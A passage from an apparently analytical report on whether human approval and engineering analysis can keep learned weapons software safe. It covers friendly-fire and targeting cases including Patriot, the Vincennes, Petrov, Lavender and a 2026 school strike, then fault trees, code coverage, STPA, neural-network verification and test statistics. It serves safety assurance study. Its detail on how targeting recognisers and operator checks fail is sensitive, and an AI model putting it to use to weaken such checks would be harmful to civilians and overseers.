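Less than two weeks later, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, it was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to search for the missile, but found a Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

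Accounts of the false report differ. Hawley's 2007 report says the jet itself was mistaken for a ballistic missile. A December 2004 *Washington Post* article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, traces the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley's later and more detailed account has the advantage of explaining why the interceptor headed for an aircraft, but settling the point would require the full investigation.

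In that account, the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The condition that failed was foresight, because he did not foresee the immediate effect of his own order. The arrangement met the definition of a human in the loop, but he released the weapon without meaning to approve anything, and an approval step gives no protection if the operator doesn't recognise it as one.

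An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and obviously hindsight. His objection seems right, because the director would have had to realise during the interceptor's flight both that his order had caused a launch and that the target was not there.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for seeking approval to be practical, and that Patriot was effectively out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody was harmed as a result.

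### Misplaced trust

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions were confirmed and one was probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

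Because of that ratio, the accident rate depends heavily on whether one divides by sorties or by engagements. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that sees the symbol for an enemy missile needs something like the per-engagement rate. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare misclassifications make up a large share of the alarms.

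In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports that operational tests before the two nights in question had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that developers had not fully fixed the problem and information about it had not reached the training courses. Those courses relied on rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

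Hawley's most important finding for a safety case is that the programme assumed operators would compensate for the known weakness in classification but never tested whether they could. A programme makes the same assumption today when it counts an operator's approval as a safeguard against a learned recogniser's errors.

Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about exactly this use of automation. By his own account, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has an interest in being credited with foresight, but the warrant officer had no obvious reason to flatter him.

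The investigators disagreed about the remedy, at least in emphasis. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's laboratory also recommended better human supervision, but by 2017 Hawley doubted that people could reliably provide it. He argues that people are poor at watching a system through long stretches when nothing happens, and that automation in the hands of "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system". The loss of the F/A-18 supports his caution, because the standby procedure was itself an added form of operator control. A later test of software that the Army wrote to correct the problems of 2003 also supports it, because Hawley's team still saw far too many friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them.

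Hawley does not rule out letting Patriot fire automatically, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each shot. He objects that the Army used a mode suited to that situation when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes

The calculated benefit of a second check depends on the assumption that the operator removes some of the machine's errors. On 3 July 1988, operators aboard the USS Vincennes instead added an error, reporting that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending when the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The ship shot down the airliner.

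The US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and received a transponder code of the kind airliners send. But the crew told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. After learning of the aircraft, he had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

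The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already in a battle and had received intelligence warnings of Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas. One operator reported a military transponder code. The Navy's formal investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft's reply. Somebody checked an airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

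Fogarty's team compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had worked as designed. They suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. Once crew members had heard "F-14", they seem to have read the numbers to match. As with the Tornado, the condition that failed was understanding, but here the correct information was on board. It was not easy to use, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller one.

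Engineers should therefore subtract the errors that people introduce from the errors they expect a human check to catch. If the operator who caught 95 of the hypothetical targeting system's 100 errors also misread one in a thousand of its 9,900 correct outputs, that would add about ten mistakes to the five missed. The total would still fall from 100 errors to about 15, but the operator would have introduced about ten of those.

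The airliner might still have been shot down if nobody had been on the ship, because accurate tracking data do not guarantee a decision to hold fire. Other people read the situation correctly, including the captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, who had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

Hawley lists the *Vincennes* among several well-known accidents that should have alerted the people responsible for human factors in Patriot, since operators did similar work on the two systems. He found no mention of any of these accidents in twenty years of Patriot programme documents.

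### Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov had reasons to doubt the Soviet satellites' warning besides the small number of missiles it reported. Soviet forces were already on alert when the satellite system, Oko, raised the alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. They had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier and feared retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*.

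Petrov had only minutes, because missiles from the United States would have landed within about half an hour and the leadership needed most of that time. In interviews decades later, including with the *Washington Post* and the BBC, he gave two reasons besides the size of the attack for reporting a false alarm. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new, and the ground-based radar operators told him they could see nothing.

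None of these three facts came from the satellites' signal. The radars were a second sensor, the size of a real attack was background knowledge, and his opinion of Oko reflected knowledge of how the system might fail. The Patriot crew that saw the Tornado lacked all three kinds of information. It had no link to another unit's air picture, its software had no realistic description of Iraq's missiles, and nobody had taught the crew that the classification could be wrong.

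All the conditions for intervention held for Petrov, yet he told the BBC that he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that one of them, in his place, would have passed the warning on. His superiors reprimanded him for leaving the logbook incomplete. If his account is right, the safeguard that night depended on which officer was on duty, and no safety case could rely on that.

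### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The *Guardian* published their accounts at the same time.

According to these officers, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked up to 37,000 people. The military had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct. The military then allowed officers to treat the list much like an order. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

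What the officers checked matters at least as much as the 20 seconds they spent checking, although the time has attracted the most attention. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the person is actually a woman. A male civil defence worker or a man with a militant's old phone would pass, even if the officer spent ten minutes listening for a man's voice. If the officers' account is accurate, they had too little time and lacked the information to notice most of the errors.

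The 10% error rate is for the software's list, so it does not measure how many errors the officers caught. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. However, the military did not attack everyone on the list, and the rate comes from a single sample that outsiders have not seen.

The Israeli military denied the main claims in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to ensure it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

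Both accounts could be partly true, since officers might take 20 seconds per target despite a rule requiring independent examination. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what they looked at could show which account is closer to the truth. Without those records, the case is a detailed allegation from several insiders, not an official finding.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A 13 July letter to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives a reported total of at least 175.

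The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Common Dreams relayed a March *New York Times* report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. According to Airwars, the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths as of June, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

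The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the Minab school strike. The fullest description of it comes from a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed officials familiar with the investigation, which several outlets have summarised. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had for years shown walls separating the school from the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

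Staff had little time to find the discrepancy. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and had prepared lists beforehand. Zee News reports that assembling and assessing a proposed target list could take hours in earlier conflicts, and that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform, reduced much of this work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near proposed targets, and none of their members reviewed the site.

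The first condition, noticing, appears to have failed. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are true, staff relied on a check that the software did not perform, while Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, could still correctly say that humans made the final decisions. A safety analysis could have listed Maven and human review as two safeguards even though neither may have worked as one.

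It remains unproven that AI chose the school. The *Washington Post* reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and rank targets in Iran. Despite its headline, *The New Indian Express* points out that the available reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack the school. House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, but no public answer settles either question.

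The error could also have happened without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at an old address. On the evidence so far, one can reasonably say only that unnamed officials consider over-reliance on AI tools a contributing cause of the Minab strike, along with stale intelligence, haste and staff cuts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Though the danger may be real, a wrong database entry would have sent a Tomahawk to the same place however little autonomy was involved.

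Other inquiries have addressed different questions or are incomplete. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, a legal conclusion that did not address software. The mission reports to the UN Human Rights Council, which the White House dismissed as having accomplished nothing for human rights. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN found the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence.

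Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The reports about Minab fit that warning, since people had the final say and the strike went ahead. But the hearing did not establish what caused the strike, and the warning would be just as reasonable if Maven turned out to have played no part.

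### How far a few cases can go

People remember these cases because something terrible happened or nearly did. An operator who refuses a bad shot rarely becomes the subject of an inquiry, so a list of famous accidents makes human checks look worse than they are. Petrov's case makes them look better than they are. He is famous because the warning was false, and his case doesn't show how often an officer in his position would have judged correctly.

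To estimate how often people miss a machine's errors, we need to count the errors they caught as well as those they missed. For Patriot in 2003, the public record includes only the two wrong engagements that crews failed to stop, so we can't calculate the rate from it. Crews missed half of the errors if they stopped two other wrong engagements during the war, but only 1% if they stopped 198.

A single well-documented accident can still disprove a claim that something won't happen. The Tornado shootdown shows that a trained crew following its procedures can fail to catch a misclassified jet. A programme can also recreate specific failures from these cases when it tests its own crew, such as a broken transponder that misleads both the software and the crew, or an order that sounds like preparation but releases a weapon.

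## What can hazard analysis and code review establish about learned software?

Hazard analysis can identify which functions of a learned system could kill people, and code review can check the program that runs it. Neither method can show how often the trained software will be wrong, or about which targets. Formal verification can prove some facts about a neural network's behaviour, but only those that engineers can express in numbers. A weapons programme that adds an operator because it can't complete the code analysis therefore still lacks evidence about the errors the operator will have to catch.

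### Functional hazard analysis

Functional hazard analysis applies almost unchanged to learned software, because a mislabelled friendly jet is in the same danger whether programmers wrote the recogniser's rules or the recogniser learned them from data.

But the analysis covers only the failures that somebody thinks of, and learned software can fail in many ways. Nagy and Miller list 31 root causes, including mislabelled training data, a lack of rare examples, and false data inserted by an enemy. They count at least 15 functions in a weapon, from transport and storage to navigation and target identification, which gives at least 465 combinations of cause and function to assess. In one of their examples, the height of a navigation point is recorded as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, and the weapon flies into the ground.

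The total gives an idea of the work involved but doesn't show that the analysis is complete. Many combinations won't apply to a particular weapon, because some of its functions use no learned software. Others are missing, because each entry pairs only one cause with one function. Two separate moves and a faulty transponder together endangered the airliner near the defended city. Checking every pair of the 465 entries would take 107,880 checks (465 × 464 ÷ 2) and still leave out combinations of three.

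An entry can also be correct without helping much. Engineers who write "lack of rare examples" beside target identification still don't know which examples are missing, so they can't add them to the training data.

Seven of the 31 causes concern the operator's trust or mistakes, such as relying too much on the system or having too little training. These causes matter more when a programme depends on an operator's approval, so a programme that adds an approving operator to lower the software's rating should review the list again.

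Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest questions that make the analysis more specific to learned software. For example, evaluators can ask whether corrupted messages from other equipment could mislead the algorithm, and whether developers can find enough realistic examples of such corruption to train it. They can also ask how well the training data represent the conditions of use. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's fictional delivery mission, the robots' image recogniser learns largely from synthetic pictures with synthetic backgrounds, so an evaluator would want to know how closely those pictures resemble a real street in the rain. These questions help a programme decide what evidence to collect, but answering them is still largely a matter of judgment.

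### Fault trees

Engineers usually set the software's failure probability to one in a fault tree, because an unsupported guess of one in 10,000 would make the mishap look 10,000 times less likely. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) quotes a Pentagon handbook that requires the value of one "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". A programme might use its code review to argue for a lower value for conventional software, but it usually can't do so for learned software, so the value stays at one.

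Smith assumes that operators fail one time in 1,000 and hardware one time in 10,000. If an operator's response is the only other barrier in a fault tree, the mishap probability is then one in 1,000. With two independent hardware mechanisms instead, it is one in 100 million. Smith places the operator's tree in software control category 2 and uses at least two hardware mechanisms to model category 3. This supports the view that a learned recogniser shouldn't get the lower criticality rating just because there is an approval step.

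The operator's error probability of one in 1,000 is a nominal value that was not measured on any crew. Under the handbook formula for human error, even low dependence on the machine would raise it to about 5%. Setting the software's failure probability to one is therefore a conservative assumption about the software, but the analysis can still underestimate operator error.

Fault trees can also hide dependence among software failures. In Smith's fictitious launcher, the probability of an inadvertent launch is about one in a million if software always fails, and about four in a trillion if each software failure has a probability of 0.1. A tenfold change in the input reduces the result roughly 270,000 times, which suggests that nearly every path to a launch includes at least five software failures and that the tree treats them as independent. If one learned model feeds all the functions involved,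 a single wrong label could make them fail together, and the true reduction could be as small as tenfold.

### Code review and coverage testing

In conventional software, a reviewer can find the lines that decide whether to launch and compare them with the requirement. Coverage testing measures how much of the program the tests run. One demanding version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

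Suppose a battery's program contains this rule: launch if the label is "missile" and either the operator has approved or the battery is in automatic mode. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Label is "missile" | Operator has approved | Automatic mode | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Launch |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Hold |
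| 3 | Yes | No | No | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Launch |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the label, so they show that the label matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for approval, and tests 3 and 4 for automatic mode. If the programmer had forgotten the approval condition, the battery would launch in test 3 and the mistake would be obvious. Tests 1 and 2 alone would have produced both results, launch and hold, without revealing the mistake.

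Now suppose that the label itself comes from a tiny learned recogniser, which calculates a score:

score = speed − 5 × reply − 3

Speed is in hundreds of metres per second, and reply is 1 if the aircraft sends a valid friendly signal and 0 if it doesn't. The program labels the aircraft "missile" if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights, which are 1 (for speed), −5 and −3.

This program has one decision with one condition, so two tests achieve full coverage, and it passes both. An aircraft flying at 800 metres per second with no reply scores 8 − 0 − 3 = 5 and gets the label "missile". An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second with a valid reply scores 2 − 5 − 3 = −6 and gets the label "friendly".

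But training on poor data might have produced a weight of zero for the reply, so that the score was just speed − 3. The same tests would give 5 and −1, and this recogniser would also pass with full coverage. A friendly jet that flies at 500 metres per second and replies correctly scores −3 in the original version and is classified as friendly, but it scores 2 in the badly trained version and is classified as a missile. Both versions have the same code, so reviewing the code or measuring its coverage can't reveal the difference.

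A full-sized neural network works in much the same way. A few lines of code repeat simple arithmetic with many weights, and a handful of images can exercise every decision in those lines. A reviewer could spot the zero in the tiny recogniser, but one well-known image classifier has 138 million weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than four years, and a single weight usually means little by itself.

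Testing every possible input isn't practical either. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, this is theoretically possible for some designs, but it takes so much computing time that even small systems are almost impossible to analyse this way. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 different forms.

Code review is still worthwhile for the conventional software that prepares a neural network's inputs, loads its weights and acts on its output. Nagy and Miller describe a ship's crew downloading new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times, but the crew believe it succeeded because the checksums (numbers used to check whether a file has arrived intact) are misplaced. Reviewers can check whether the weapon's software would reject such a file, but they can't tell from the code whether an intact file would make the weapon behave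 safely.

### The operator as a controller

Functional hazard analysis and fault trees mainly identify things that can fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when everything works as specified. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead in a planned test. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

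Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, people and software, that send commands and receive feedback. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that become dangerous in a particular situation, and then work out how each one could occur.

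Each controller relies on a model of what it controls. A software controller's model might be a stored list of aircraft that the radar is tracking, while an operator's model is a belief about what the system is doing. A controller with a wrong model can issue a harmful command even if every part of the system works correctly.

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA in 2005 to look for ways its ballistic missile defences could launch by accident. Since the real design is secret, Leveson illustrates the analysis with a fictional interceptor system:

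- **Hazard:** an inadvertent launch.
- **Control action:** the fire control computer sends the command "Fire Enable", after which the launch station can accept a target and proceed towards a launch.
- **Unsafe control action:** the computer sends "Fire Enable" when there is no threat.
- **Normal conditions for the command:** an operator has entered "Weapons Free", and the system has at least one active track.
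- **How it could go wrong:** operators choose when the software should stop treating a track as active, for example after a confirmed interception or a period without radar contact. If they deselect every option, old tracks remain active indefinitely. An accidental "Weapons Free" then enables the launch station immediately, even though the system isn't tracking any current threat.

In this scenario, the operator may reasonably but wrongly believe that "Weapons Free" does nothing while the sky is empty. A designer could make it impossible to deselect all the options, which would be a stronger remedy than telling the operator to be careful. The same study found that a test command could reach a live launcher during a short delay in updating the launcher's status, and that "Fire Enable" and "Fire Disable" could arrive in the wrong order.

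The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 followed a similar pattern, because the order to bring launchers to ready was dangerous only while the batteries were in automatic mode. Analysts using STPA ask when such an order would be unsafe, but they might still not have found the problem in time, since it is much easier to see after the accident.

STPA remains useful when one of the controllers is learned. Analysts can record that an operator might approve a launch because the recogniser has mislabelled a friendly jet, and then require an independent source of identification. They don't need to know why the recogniser made the mistake. They can also examine combinations of commands, such as moving the radar while the patrol is away. But a planner that can direct every radar, patrol and battery creates far more combinations than analysts can list, and STPA doesn't show which ones a trained planner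 will choose.

STPA also doesn't produce a failure rate. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, proposes replacing probability in the military risk matrix with the effectiveness of a safeguard. Its categories distinguish between reduction through design, detection with a response, and training and procedures. This would discourage programmes from treating operator training as equal to a design change, but it wouldn't show how often a particular operator catches an error.

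Leveson says evaluations have found STPA much more powerful than older techniques. She developed it, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. She doesn't claim STPA can make AI trustworthy. She calls AI "unassurable" for nuclear command systems and wants designers to prohibit it there, because she expects that even new methods of analysis won't justify enough confidence in the foreseeable future.

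Her conclusion concerns systems in which one failure could start a nuclear war, so it doesn't automatically apply to a munition with a small warhead over empty sea. But both present the same difficulty of justifying confidence in learned behaviour. The essay mostly asserts this difficulty rather than demonstrating it, and formal verification partly addresses it.

### Formal verification of neural networks

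Formal verification checks mathematically whether a property holds for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. A property has a condition on the inputs and a requirement for the output. For the tiny recogniser, an engineer might require the label to be "friendly" whenever the aircraft sends a valid reply and flies at no more than 700 metres per second.

The score rises with speed, so the engineer only needs to check the highest speed. The original recogniser gives 7 − 5 − 3 = −1, which is below zero, and slower aircraft score even lower, so the property is true for all of them. The badly trained recogniser gives 7 − 3 = 4, which is a counterexample. Through verification, the engineer has found a difference between the recognisers that full code coverage missed.

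Verifying real networks requires specialised software, which researchers compare at an annual competition. The main track had 16 sets of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). By 2026 it had 24, with 3,373 problems in total, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The best tool settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The organisers and contributors chose the problems and set the time limits, so these figures don't show what share of weapons software the tool could verify.

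The networks and properties varied widely:

| Use of the network | Number of weights | Number of inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a stated region |
| Simulated control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within its safety limits from every certified state |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets a rule for stated ranges of the aircraft's situation |
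| Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Classifying large images | 138 million | About 150,000 | The same, for changes to one pixel or many |

Size alone therefore doesn't decide whether verification is possible. The properties checked for the largest network concern small changes to particular pictures, while those for the smaller controllers can cover whole ranges of situations. In the simulated control tasks, the property even covers later consequences, namely whether a system that starts out safe will stay safe. But proving this requires a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond. A planner defending a city would need a model of the enemy, the weather and other forces, with far more than six inputs.

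Proofs about image classifiers also cover fewer images than the classifiers label correctly. Ladner and colleagues report one network that classified 83.5% of small test images correctly, but verification could certify only 66% as both correctly labelled and safe against any change of up to 2 steps, on a scale of 255, in each colour value. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% of images correctly, and 35% were certified against changes of that size. The tool ran out of time on some of the uncertified images, so they aren't all known errors.

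The permitted changes can be tiny compared with those in a war. One set of problems tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone's camera moves much farther, and smoke or a torn uniform can change an image in ways that no small range of pixel values can describe.

These tools can't prove a property such as "never selects a civilian" because an engineer would first have to write a condition on pixel values that holds for every image showing a civilian and for no other image, and nobody can write one. Two identical images might even show a farmer in one case and a fighter in the other, since a person's legal status can depend on conduct that the camera didn't record. The network would have to give the same answer for both.

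An engineer could prove a substitute property instead. In one set of competition problems, a second network generates road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verification tool checks that the first network's predicted distance is close to the chosen one. A programme could build a generator for images of civilians and try to prove that the recogniser rejects all of them. The proof would apply only to images the generator can produce, so it wouldn't cover construction workers carrying pipes if the generator never produced them.

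Robustness is an even weaker substitute. It means that small changes to an image don't alter its label, so a robust recogniser that mistakes a worker for a fighter will make the same mistake in all slightly changed versions of that image.

Some properties involving targets, such as the rule about friendly replies, are practical to write down when a recogniser uses a few measured quantities. Proving that the software follows this rule would be valuable, but it wouldn't have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft's transponder sent no reply.

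The verification tools can also be wrong. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no competing tool finds a counterexample. The second-placed tool had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. This suggests rapid progress, but a weapons programme would need better grounds for trusting a proof than a competition result. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

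### Safety cases

No single method is enough, so a programme has to explain how its evidence fits together. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Researchers at the University of York have published two guides to writing safety cases. Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers the learned component, including its requirements, data and verification. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), covers the whole system.

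SACE begins with the claim that the system is safe enough throughout its life, then divides it into a claim that the system is safe within its operating envelope and a claim that it remains safe outside it. The programme supports the claim about safety within the envelope by identifying dangerous scenarios, specifying how the system must operate to prevent them, and showing that the design meets that specification. It also has to justify its confidence in each step, for example by arguing that the list of scenarios is complete enough.

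The programme must show that the system can recognise the boundary of the envelope, cross it safely and follow a strategy that keeps risk low outside it. The guidance includes cases in which a human operator takes control, so the programme must still show that the system is safe after a handover.

For the air-defence battery, one necessary claim might be that the operator rejects enough of the recogniser's wrong labels. The evidence could include an independent source of identification, the time available for each decision, and the crew's measured miss rate. If the programme hasn't measured the miss rate, a reviewer can see that the claim lacks support, which the software criticality matrix would not show.

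A clear argument can still rest on poor evidence. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone else has already defined "sufficiently safe". Their guidance covers individual systems before deployment. It excludes the added risks of several autonomous systems working together and safety management after systems enter service, so a swarm of cooperating drones, or a recogniser that receives regular updates, would need further arguments.

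### What analysis establishes and what it leaves open

Together, these methods can establish:

- which functions could cause a catastrophic mishap, among the failures that engineers have considered
- how heavily a design relies on the operator if the software fails
- whether the conventional code around a network meets its requirements
- some situations in which a normal command or approval becomes dangerous
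- that a network obeys a numerical rule for every input in a stated range, if the verification tool is correct.

They leave open:

- how often the trained software will be wrong in use
- whether its errors will occur in the same cases that mislead the operator
- which failures, and combinations of failures, are missing from the analysis
- whether the training data resemble the conditions in which the weapon will fight
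- where a planner's long series of individually correct recommendations will lead
- how many of the software's errors a real crew will catch, which a programme can learn only from trials.

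## What can testing establish, and how many trials would it take?

If a weapon completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. Establishing a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Both figures assume that the trials resemble combat, that the software stays the same, and that no enemy is looking for the weapon's weaknesses. Testing the operator takes even longer, because only trials in which the machine is wrong show whether the operator catches its errors.

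### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a programme tests an air-defence recogniser on radar tracks of friendly jets. Each track is one trial, and the recogniser fails if it labels the jet a missile. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A recogniser with a failure rate of 1% would pass 100 trials in a row 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a perfect score on 100 trials is weak evidence that the rate is lower than that. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence. This means that a recogniser with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

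(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials, at ten minutes each, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 3 weeks |
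| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 57 years |

One in a million is roughly where the military risk matrix starts to call a mishap "improbable".

A good recogniser can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the rate claimed in the first row, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A programme that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs either a recogniser far better than its claim or a budget for extra trials.

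### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would have to run one copy of the software for more than a million years before they could expect to see a failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

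*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how confident an observer with no prior opinion of a program should be after watching it run without failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have watched a billion already. An observer with strong prior reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

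According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Many weapons are easier to test than an aircraft's controls, which may process ten inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a day, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they could test for the same reliability target in about 16 months. A recogniser is fairly close to this case, since a battery makes few firing decisions and a computer can replay recorded tracks quickly. At a tenth of a second each, 3 million tracks would take three and a half days.

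The difficulty is getting 3 million different tracks, each with a known identity. If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign had produced one usable recording, a programme would need recordings from 73 such campaigns. Repeating the same few thousand tracks would use computer time without adding evidence.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs with one fault removed to less than 0.1% with six removed. To reach the aircraft target at that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where a 3.6-fold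 increase in the time between failures took nearly 12 times as much testing.

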